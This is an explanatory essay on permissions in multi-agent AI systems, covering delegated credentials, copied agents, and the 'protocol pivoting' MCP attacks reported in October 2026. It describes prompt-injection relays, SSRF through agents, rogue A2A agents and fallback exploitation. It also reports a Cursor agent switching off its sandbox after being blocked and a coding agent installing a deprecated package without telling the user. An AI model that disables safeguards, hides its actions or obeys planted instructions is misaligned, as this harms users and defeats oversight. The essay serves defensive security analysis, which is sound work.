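MCP's developers revised its authorisation rules on 28 July 2026. An agent can now start with few rights and request more when a tool needs them. But the rules cover only the connection between an agent's software and a tool server. They do not require an agent to pass on fewer rights than it holds when it delegates to another.

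Commercial platforms have similar gaps. According to *Authorization Architectures*, an agent on Amazon's Bedrock Agents calls a collaborator with the permissions of the agent's role, not a reduced version of what the user granted. Many operators also don't use existing protections. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey in which Zhou and colleagues found that more than 40 percent of 7,973 MCP servers on the internet offered tools without any authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

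## Copied agents: what happens to permissions when one becomes many

A credential tied to one agent protects a service only if the service can tell that agent from all others. In the 1990s, researchers studying mobile agents found that they could not reliably tell a program from its clone. Mobile agents were programs that could pause on one computer, move over the network to another and continue there. They could search a large database on the computer that stored it and return with only the results, and they could keep working after their owners had switched off the devices that sent them out.

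### Programs that moved between computers

*Security for Mobile Agents*, by Farmer, Guttman and Swarup, gives the example of an agent that looks for a flight. It visits one airline's server, stores the fares and goes on to a competitor's server to compare. The second airline controls the computer the agent is now running on, so it can raise the first airline's fares in the agent's memory. The first airline can also cheat, by changing the number of seats to book from two to 100 before the agent leaves. If the competitor is cheaper, the agent reserves 100 seats there, and later customers have to fly with the first airline because the competitor's flight looks full.

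In their other example, a security agent visits a suspect machine, lists the programs running there and takes the list back to its home machine. Whoever controls the suspect machine can swap the two machines' addresses in the agent's memory and restart it. The agent then collects information from its home machine and delivers it to the attacker. The author's signature on the agent's code is still valid because the code hasn't changed.

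Farmer and colleagues (1996) proposed a remedy called state appraisal in a companion paper. The agent carries a function that checks its current data on arrival, and the result determines which rights it gets. Jansen and Karygiannis (1999), in *Mobile Agent Security*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain that both the agent's author and its owner can write such checks. An agent that violates a condition that should always hold may get no rights, while one that fails a lesser condition may get only some.

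State appraisal catches only changes that someone foresaw. A check could reject an order for 100 seats when the customer wanted two, but a fare changed from $300 to $340 would still look ordinary. Jansen and Karygiannis were unsure how well the method would work in practice, because an agent's data can take many forms.

By then, researchers had good methods for protecting a computer from visiting agents. Authors could sign their code, computers could encrypt an agent in transit, and a host could restrict what the agent did. Protecting the agent from the host was much harder, since the host could read and change whatever the agent carried. Yee wrote in *A Sanctuary for Mobile Agents* (1997) that agents using the usual methods had no hope of keeping a cryptographic key secret from a malicious server.

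Nobody could reliably tell a clone from the original. A new signature requires a secret key, which agents could not safely carry, so the clone's code and signed data had to be identical to the original's. Only the unsigned data could differ, and someone might have tampered with that. Jansen and Karygiannis describe how an attacker could exploit this by intercepting an agent with an order to buy something and sending out several copies. Each copy would look genuine, and the owner would buy more than intended.

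Copies could also provide protection against malicious computers. An owner could send several copies of an agent along different routes and accept the result most of them returned, so one malicious computer could not decide the outcome. This worked only if most of the computers were honest, and it did not protect against the agents' own mistakes, since all the copies ran the same code.

In a follow-up paper, *Privilege Management of Mobile Agents*, Jansen and Karygiannis (2000) suggested recording an agent's rights in a signed certificate outside the agent, like a passport. Delegated credentials for AI agents follow a similar idea. NIST withdrew Jansen and Karygiannis's first study in 2018 because technology had become much more complex than the systems it covered, not because anyone had solved the remaining problems.

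AI agents avoid some of these problems because they usually don't move between computers. The model runs on a provider's servers, and the harness runs on a computer that the agent's owner controls or rents. The harness can keep secret keys away from the model and give each copy its own identity. The system can therefore usually tell copies apart, but someone has to set it up to do so.

### One credential for many copies

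An AI agent's harness can start a copy within seconds, and the easiest way to give the copy access is to let it use the original's credential. But if twenty copies of a customer service agent share one account, the log shows the same name for every refund. If one copy pays a refund because of an instruction planted in a message, investigators may not know which copy or which message was involved.

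The shared account also makes it hard to stop only the hijacked copy. If the company cancels the credential, the other nineteen copies stop working too. If it then issues a new one to every copy, the hijacked copy gets it as well.

Reid and colleagues therefore recommend giving each running instance a lasting identifier that distinguishes it from otherwise identical copies, and linking that identifier to a named person responsible for the agent. In their view, mature standards already provide the technology for this, so a company that cannot trace an agent's actions to a responsible person has left a gap in its own controls.

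An identifier helps investigators find a copy but does not limit what the copy can do. If twenty copies have separate names but the same broad rights, an attacker still has twenty agents to try to deceive. Identifiers also help less when no single action caused the harm. If several copies each send a customer one reasonable reminder about a bill, the customer may feel harassed.

A new agent can have more permissions than the agent that started it. Reid and colleagues describe a variant of the confused deputy in which an agent that lacks permission for an action sets up and launches another agent that has that permission. Attenuated credentials prevent this if the platform applies them whenever an agent starts another, as well as when it hands a task to an existing one.

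### Limits that multiply

A company may let its purchasing agent spend $500 a day without approval. If the company starts 20 copies with the same limit, together they can spend $10,000 a day, even though nobody has raised the limit and each copy obeys it.

The same thing happens with limits that have nothing to do with money. An alarm that goes off when an agent reads more than 1,000 customer records in a day won't go off if 20 copies read 900 each, a total of 18,000. An attacker who controls several copies can keep each one below the threshold. This pools the copies' permissions, even though they all have the same ones.

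The company could divide the original limit and let each copy spend $25. This is simple, and the copies don't have to communicate. But no copy could then pay a $30 bill, even if the others had spent nothing.

A shared budget of $500 is more flexible, but the software has to reserve money before a copy spends it. Otherwise, all 20 copies could check the budget at the same moment, find $500 available and each spend it. With reservations, once one copy claims the full amount, the others can't spend anything. But every purchase then depends on one central counter, and if the counter fails, no copy can buy anything.

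Copies that can start more copies also need a shared limit on their total number. If each agent may start three subagents and this continues for four levels, the first agent ends up with 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 agents below it, even though no agent has started more than three. Reid and colleagues recommend that the platform limit how many subagents can run at once, as well as their total use of computing resources and outside services.

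Copying an agent adds approval requests without adding people to review them. If each of 20 copies asks for approval 12 times an hour, a single reviewer gets 240 requests an hour, or one every 15 seconds. Reid and colleagues advise companies to set a maximum workload for each reviewer. Once requests exceed it, the system should slow down or pause less important agents until the company can add reviewers. They also suggest slipping in requests known to be bad, to see how many the reviewers catch.

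### Rare errors in a large number of copies

An error that is rare in one agent can become likely in a large group. Suppose each of 100 copies has a 1 percent chance of making a serious mistake during a task, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one copy makes the mistake is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 percent

The independence assumption matters because it changes the risk, even though the average number of mistakes is one either way. If the copies always made the same mistake at the same time, there would be a 99 percent chance of no mistakes and a 1 percent chance of 100. Independent errors are worse if the mistake is publishing a password, since one copy is enough. If the mistake is sending a payment to the wrong account, shared errors can be worse, because a company might recover from one such payment but not from 100 on the same afternoon.

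Real copies probably fall somewhere between these extremes. They share a model and therefore its weaknesses, but they read different material, and a model's answers can vary even when the input is the same. Both properties can help an attacker. Because copies can respond differently, each one gives the attacker another chance. In He and colleagues' experiments, the attack on Claude Code without permission review succeeded in 31.7 percent of attempts. At that rate, the chance of it succeeding against at least one of ten copies would be about 98 percent if the attempts were independent. An attacker who can buy the same product can also exploit the shared weaknesses by testing an attack on their own copy until it works, then using it against everyone else's.

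### When one copy approves another's work

Many organisations require two people to approve a large payment, because the second may notice what the first missed. If two AI agents approve it instead, the benefit of the second approval depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of two agents wrongly approves 1 percent of requests. The table shows how often both wrongly approve the same request, depending on how likely the second is to fail when the first has.

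| Chance that the second fails when the first has failed | Requests that both wrongly approve | Per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.01% | 100 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 100% (always fail together) | 1% | 10,000 |

If two approving agents always fail on the same requests, the second adds no protection. If their failures are fairly weakly correlated, the second agent keeps most of its benefit, but more bad requests get through than if the failures were independent. For example, if the second agent misses 1% of all bad requests but 10% of those the first agent misses, ten times as many get past both as would with independent failures.

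It is hard to say which row describes two copies of a real agent. The figure of about 60 percent from the earlier comparison of language models does not answer this, because it measures how often two models' wrong answers match, not how often the second model is wrong when the first one is. The comparison also covered different models. Copies of one model should share even more weaknesses, but the comparison did not measure how many more.

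Copies can become more alike when they see each other's answers. Reid and colleagues cite work by Weng and colleagues, who found that a range of leading models tend to adopt the opinion of the agents around them. They suggest hiding the other agents' answers until each has given its own. This stops the agents from influencing each other, but it does not remove a weakness they all had from the start.

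Designers also can't assume that copies will stay separate. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents running on several models in an OpenAI evaluation communicated through a shared service, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Using a different model as the second approver should help, since it may have different weaknesses, but it is no guarantee. In the AI Village, for example, the false belief about a contact list spread among models from several companies.

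What the second approver sees may matter just as much. If it receives only the first agent's summary of an invoice, it cannot notice that the summary contains the wrong account number. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a system with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small share of earlier errors. A second approver should therefore get the original invoice. For some checks, a conventional program is better still, because it can compare the account number with the supplier's file and persuasive text in the invoice will not affect the result.

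The rule that two agents must approve a request also has to define which agents count as separate. If an agent can start a copy of itself and the system counts the copy as a separate approver, the agent can in effect approve its own request. Requiring separate identifiers wouldn't prevent this, because the agent and its copy would each have one. The system has to check what the approvers have in common, such as their model, their instructions and the person or agent that started them.

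### Copies that outlive their supervisor

Suppose an orchestrator starts ten subagents to update prices in an online shop. An employee notices that the orchestrator is using the wrong exchange rate and shuts it down. Unless the designers planned for this, the subagents may keep changing prices without the orchestrator's supervision.

Reid and colleagues describe this problem of orphaned instances but give no figure for how often it happens. They recommend that shutting down an orchestrator also shut down its subagents and any agents those have started. This works when someone stops the orchestrator in an orderly way, but an orchestrator that crashes may not be able to send the shutdown signal.

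They therefore also recommend a time limit after which an agent stops by itself. A subagent with a limit of ten minutes can continue for at most ten minutes after its supervisor has gone. But the limit is useless if the subagent can start a replacement with a fresh ten minutes. The platform could prevent this with a rule similar to the one for attenuated rights:

expiry time(child) ≤ expiry time(parent)

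Long tasks would then need renewals from an agent or person who is still in charge. If nobody renews the permission, the work ends.

A company may need to stop an agent, or to revoke some of its permissions while it keeps running. For example, it may want the price agents to keep reading the catalogue but no longer change it. If the shop's software checks their permission to make changes only when a job starts, revoking that permission has no effect until the job ends. Reid and colleagues say that a change in permissions has to interrupt agents mid-task. They recommend checking permissions again before every privileged action, especially after a delay, a retry or a handover.

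Checking a copy's permissions can be slow if a service has to query a central system every time. A signed token is faster because the service can verify it alone, but without further checks a revoked token keeps working until it expires. With many copies, even a short delay can be expensive. If 20 copies can each spend $10 a minute and their tokens are valid for 15 more minutes, they can still spend 20 × $10 × 15 = $3,000 after the owner has withdrawn permission. Tokens that last one minute would reduce this to at most $200 but would need renewing far more often. The owner might accept longer-lasting tokens for reading a catalogue and require a central check for every payment.

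Stopping an agent immediately can itself cause damage. An agent that moves stock between two warehouses might have removed 50 boxes from one list and not yet added them to the other. The system should be able to complete or undo such a step. Reid and colleagues want human reviewers to be able to stop agents, withdraw their access to tools, and roll back actions that are not yet final.

### Why copying can make a system safer

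A copy doesn't need all the rights of the original. Jansen and Karygiannis suggested something like this for mobile agents in 1999. A "window shopping" agent could collect prices from sellers without being able to spend money or sign anything. Another agent, which stayed at home with the secret key, could then make the purchase. If a malicious seller captured the travelling agent, its owner could tolerate the loss.

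A company can start a separate copy of an AI agent for each customer. Each copy can access only that customer's records, and it stops when it has answered the customer's question. An attacker who hijacks a copy can reach only those records. Separate copies also reduce the risk of accidental leaks, because a copy that has seen only one customer's information cannot reveal another's. It therefore doesn't have to keep track of which customer may see which information. Reid and colleagues report that leading models systematically fail tests of this ability, and that they do worse as conversations get longer.

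An operator can also replace a copy at once. If a copy has read a suspicious email, the operator can stop it and start a new one with fewer rights. The same can be done for a thousand copies, provided the system can identify them and their credentials are separate. ISAF's commander had no such option when a contingent came with unsuitable caveats. He had to work with the troops that governments had sent, and sometimes wait a day for an answer from a capital.

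The new copy starts without the planted text in its conversation, but it runs the same model and has the same weaknesses, so it may also be deceived if it opens the same email. The old copy may also have saved the instruction in a shared file or a memory that its replacement will read. Replacing the old copy does not recall any messages it has already sent.

Copies with narrow access can also miss things that one agent with broad access would notice. If 50 customers report the same forged invoice to 50 separate copies, each copy may treat the complaint as isolated. The company could add a monitoring agent that reads all the complaints but cannot change an account or contact a customer. The company would have to protect this agent carefully because of its broad access, but an attacker who deceived it could not use it to make a payment.

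Copying seems more likely to make a system safer when the platform gives each copy its own narrow, short-lived credential and counts spending and other activity across all copies. When copies share an account and each has the original's full limits, every new copy increases the damage that one mistake or attack can do. This judgement rests on how the mechanisms work, because Reid and colleagues recommend many of these controls but do not compare the two arrangements in an experiment.

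## Rerouted requests: the protocol attacks reported in October 2026

If one agent refuses an attacker's request, the attacker can try a more lenient agent or get a trusted agent to pass the request on. In October 2026, news outlets reported that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, had demonstrated attacks that used the second method. The systems he tested were connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase, the software companies Weaviate and Rapid7, the French state's digital directorate and the US federal government. All the attacks involved the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard link between AI applications and tools.

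### How the relay works

The fullest press account is *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, an article on a French website for programmers. It describes an attacker who targets a helper agent, such as one that translates documents or analyses data, because these agents often have weak filters or none. The helper passes the attacker's instruction as a task to the next agent, which carries it out because it trusts every other agent inside the company by default.

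Suppose a company's payroll server accepts requests only from the company's own network, so a stranger who contacts it directly gets an error. The stranger then submits a document for translation that contains an instruction to fetch a page from the payroll server. The translation agent cannot reach the server, but it passes the instruction to a data agent that can. The server answers the data agent's request because it comes from inside the network, without checking who started it.

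Security experts call this server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to make a network request that the attacker could not make directly. The news site Infobae says such attacks are hard to detect because each agent may be doing what its designers intended.

Mohiuddin's own account, *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), which gives his surname as Syed, describes a longer route in four steps. First, an agent reads a planted instruction. It then uses an MCP tool to contact an internal service. Next, it delegates a task to a second agent through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google for communication between agents, and the second agent inherits the first agent's trust. Finally, the second agent negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting"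 because the attacker enters through one protocol and continues through another.

Mohiuddin's draft is an individual submission to the IETF, not a standard. Its test results come from servers deliberately set up with the flaws, and it does not report validating them on systems in real use. But it dates from June, before Google and Rapid7 published or fixed their flaws, so his later evidence may be stronger.

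The draft recommends treating everything an agent sends to a tool as untrusted, restricting which network addresses a tool can reach, and logging each call so investigators can trace it. These measures would make individual tools safer, but the draft offers no specific remedy for the handover from one protocol to another, which it says needs further analysis.

### The flaws at Google and Rapid7

Google's flaw was in MCP Toolbox for Databases, which connects agents to databases and other sources. Google described it on 31 July in an entry in the CVE Program's public catalogue of software flaws, *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), which credits Mohiuddin with the discovery. An attacker could supply a specially written path, the part of a web address after the site's name. If the site answered with a redirect, the toolbox followed it without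 checking where it led, even to a service inside the company's network.

Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10, or "high". NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the US government's page on the flaw, repeated Google's score and did not yet include one from NVD. According to the French article, Google fixed the flaw by adding lists of permitted and forbidden network addresses. The toolbox now rejects an unsafe base address at startup rather than at the first request. Mohiuddin praised the fix and said that most MCP servers lacked this level of protection.

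Anyone who could influence the path could exploit the flaw Google describes, either directly or through a planted prompt, so an attack does not need a second agent. Google's score counts serious harm to the toolbox but none to other systems, so it doesn't measure how far an attacker could get by moving from agent to agent. The entry mentions no known exploitation.

Rapid7's flaw was rated only 2.7, and the company fixed it in September. The press accounts do not explain what the flaw allowed or how the fix works. According to the French article, an attacker could in every case have made one agent pass malicious instructions to others. Google's entry on its own flaw does not confirm this, so Mohiuddin remains the main source for the claim about all six organisations.

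### Is it a new kind of attack?

*Protocol Pivoting* (2026), a preprint from May, defines the term as the press later did and presents the technique as a new class of attack. But Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, considers it a form of prompt injection, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*.

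Vervier's objection fits the definition by Siu and colleagues, because an agent follows an instruction from an unauthorised source. Other parts of the attack are not new either. Gong and Qian showed in 1994 that connecting two secure systems can create a forbidden route. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) examined weaknesses in the connection between MCP and A2A two months before the preprint appeared. Programmers have also known about unsafe redirects for decades.

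But "prompt injection" describes only how the attack starts. The last agent in the chain may never see the stranger's document. It receives a task from another agent, possibly reworded, so a filter that looks for suspicious text in outside documents has nothing to examine. A company that treated the problem only as prompt injection might protect the agents that read outside material and leave the handovers between agents unchecked. Vervier seems right about the classification, though a separate name may still lead more companies to test those handovers.

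### Three reasons a request changes route

In an attacker's relay, planted text directs a request to an agent or tool that has rights the attacker lacks. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw Lets Hidden PR Comments Hijack AI Review* (2026) describes a well-documented example from July. Azure DevOps is a Microsoft service where programmers store code and review each other's changes. The company Manifold Security hid a comment in the description of a proposed change. A human reviewer could not see it on the web page, but the reviewer's agent received it.

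In the test, the agent started an automated job in another project, read a confidential page that the attacker could not open, and posted its contents where the attacker could read them. The agent was allowed to make all these calls. The attack worked with two coding assistants, but it required a reviewer with more access than the attacker and an agent that could use its tools without asking for approval.

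An orchestrator may also send a request to another agent because it seems better suited to the task, as ServiceNow's did. An attacker can exploit this by offering a rogue agent that seems to be the best choice. In April 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Demonstrate How MCP Prompt Injection Can Be Used for Both Attack* (2025), the security firm Trustwave showed that a rogue agent on A2A could attract all requests by lying about its abilities. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes rogue agents that imitate the names and skills of legitimate ones.

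Agents can choose badly without an attacker, too. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports on sessions in which coding agents installed or suggested abandoned MCP servers. In 98 percent of these, the agent had apparently taken the server's name from its training data. In one session, the agent looked up a package, saw a deprecation notice, and installed it anyway without telling the user. The Glow Labs researchers looked only at sessions involving abandoned servers, so their figures don't show how often agents choose one.

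Automatic fallback means that software tries another model, agent or service when the first refuses or fails. For instance, a company might send requests to a second model whenever the first is overloaded. This is harmless if both models follow the same rules. But if the software treats a refusal like any other failure, it will automatically send the refused request to the second model. An attacker might also overload a strict model so that requests go to a more lenient one.

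No published case from 2025 or 2026 appears to show an attacker exploiting fallback between models. The closest example involves a single agent. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test in which a web page hid a command behind a harmless-looking button, and the user approved it. The coding assistant Cursor normally runs commands in a sandbox, which limits what they can do. When the sandbox blocked this one, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction to do so. This did not happen every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October.

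### Why the most lenient agent sets the rule

When several agents must all approve a request, the strictest one decides. When a request can go from agent to agent until one accepts it, the most lenient one does. Let A₁ be the set of requests that the first agent will accept and has permission to carry out, A₂ the same set for the second, and so on. With five agents, the requests that can succeed are:

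A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ A₃ ∪ A₄ ∪ A₅

This is the opposite of Android's intersection rule, under which each handover could only reduce what a request could do. Adding a strict agent to the union removes nothing from it, but adding a lenient one may make many more requests possible, even if nobody changes the other agents' rules.

Protection can also differ between routes into one agent. In the Azure DevOps agent, Microsoft had already marked outside text from wiki pages and build logs as untrusted. The tool that fetched proposed changes lacked this protection, so the attacker's text entered there. A Glow researcher described a similar problem with harnesses that install abandoned servers, telling Help Net Security, "If one harness fixes it, the others stay open."

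MCP makes uneven protection more likely because it lets each server's developers make important decisions, including how users prove their identity and what rights the server has. *One Is a Fluke, 3 Is a Pattern*, from the internet company Akamai, examined about 300 official MCP servers and found vulnerabilities in three widely used projects. One of the problems was missing authentication.

### Five agents and one forbidden request

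Even equally strict agents offer less protection together than each does alone. Suppose five agents can all carry out a forbidden request, and each wrongly accepts it 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, an attacker who tries all five succeeds with a probability of:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23, or 23 percent

If the five agents always make the same errors, as copies of one agent might, the attacker's chance of success stays at 5 percent even after trying them all. If no two of them ever make an error on the same request, it rises to 25 percent. Using different models, which is useful when two agents must both approve a payment, therefore helps an attacker who needs only one agent to accept a request.

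If all five agents wrongly accept the request 5 percent of the time, the attacker's chance of success is 23 percent. If one of them accepts it 40 percent of the time instead, that chance rises to 51 percent. Reducing one strict agent's error rate from 5 to 1 percent would then lower the attacker's chance only to 49 percent. A company with a limited budget should therefore improve its weakest agent first, or take away that agent's permission to carry out the request.

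### Sharing refusals

The five agents could also keep a shared record of refusals and check it before accepting a request. If the record caught every repeated request, the attacker would effectively have one attempt, with a 5 percent chance of success. But an attacker can reword a request, so the record will probably miss some repeats. The table assumes that the agents' errors are independent and that the record has the same chance of catching each repeat.

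| Repeats that the record catches | Attacker's chance of success with five agents |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| Half | 14% |
| 80% | 9% |
| All | 5% |

These figures come from calculations rather than tests. They suggest that even an imperfect record could be worthwhile, but its value depends on how well it can be used to identify reworded requests. Recording the action and its target, such as "send the customer list to an outside address", would help because these change less than the wording. It would also avoid storing the attacker's text, which could deceive the next agent that reads it. The record should not rely on the sender's name alone, because a relayed request appears to come from a trusted agent.

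A shared record also spreads mistakes. Suppose each agent wrongly refuses 5 percent of legitimate requests. If a customer can try all five agents, all of them will refuse only about one request in 3.2 million, again assuming independent errors. If the first refusal is final, the customer is wrongly turned away once in 20 requests. An attacker could also submit suspicious versions of an ordinary request so that the agents later refuse the real one. A person should therefore be able to review and reverse refusals.

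The record should also give the reason for each refusal. An agent may refuse because nobody should carry out the request, or only because it lacks the necessary permission. Blocking every further attempt makes sense in the first case, but in the second it could stop the request from reaching an agent that is allowed to help.

### Rerouting to close a coverage gap

Suppose a customer writes to her bank at night to report a stolen card. The agent that answers enquiries is allowed to read her account but not to block the card. If it refuses and no other agent handles the request, the thief can keep spending. An orchestrator can close this coverage gap by sending the request to an agent that is allowed to block cards.

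If the bank uses credentials that agents can only restrict further when passing them on, the enquiry agent cannot give another agent the right to block cards, because it lacks that right itself. The request should therefore go back to the orchestrator, which can issue a new credential based on what the customer may do with her own card, provided the orchestrator's own rights cover this.

The card agent also needs confirmation that the request came from the customer and that the bank has verified her identity. Otherwise a stranger could use the same route to block someone else's card. Helpful rerouting like this and an attacker's relay both pass a request from an agent that cannot carry it out to one that can. They differ in whether the person who started the request is entitled to the result. The last agent can check this only if every handover preserves the record of where the request came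 from.

Rerouting cannot help if no agent within reach has the permission. The bank would then need an employee on call or an agent that had been given the permission in advance. If the orchestrator keeps trying other agents anyway, it wastes time and increases the chance that one of them wrongly accepts the request.

### Faster and less visible than a coalition

ISAF's commanders rerouted missions too, but a capital could take a day to answer, and soldiers also had to travel. An orchestrator can find another agent and hand over the task within seconds. The stolen card is closer to what happened at Svinjare in Kosovo, where the Polish riot unit had to leave because of trouble elsewhere. But in such a case, a software platform can start another copy of a permitted agent while the first keeps working.

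When a contingent refused, an officer had to say so. The commander therefore usually knew which one had refused and could decide openly whether to ask another, whose officers could ask why the first had declined. In a chain of agents, however, the last one may see only an ordinary request from another agent. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the A2A protocol, notes that agents on A2A hide their internal state by design. An agent that delegates a task therefore cannot verify what the recipient does with the data or credentials it receives.

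Because agents act quickly, people also have less time to notice a mistake than a national government had before it approved a mission. Software can partly compensate by recording every refusal and handover, which would give investigators a fuller history than ISAF had of its undeclared caveats. A bank could also let agents automatically reroute requests to block a card, since it can unblock the card later, but require an employee's approval before a rerouted request moves money.
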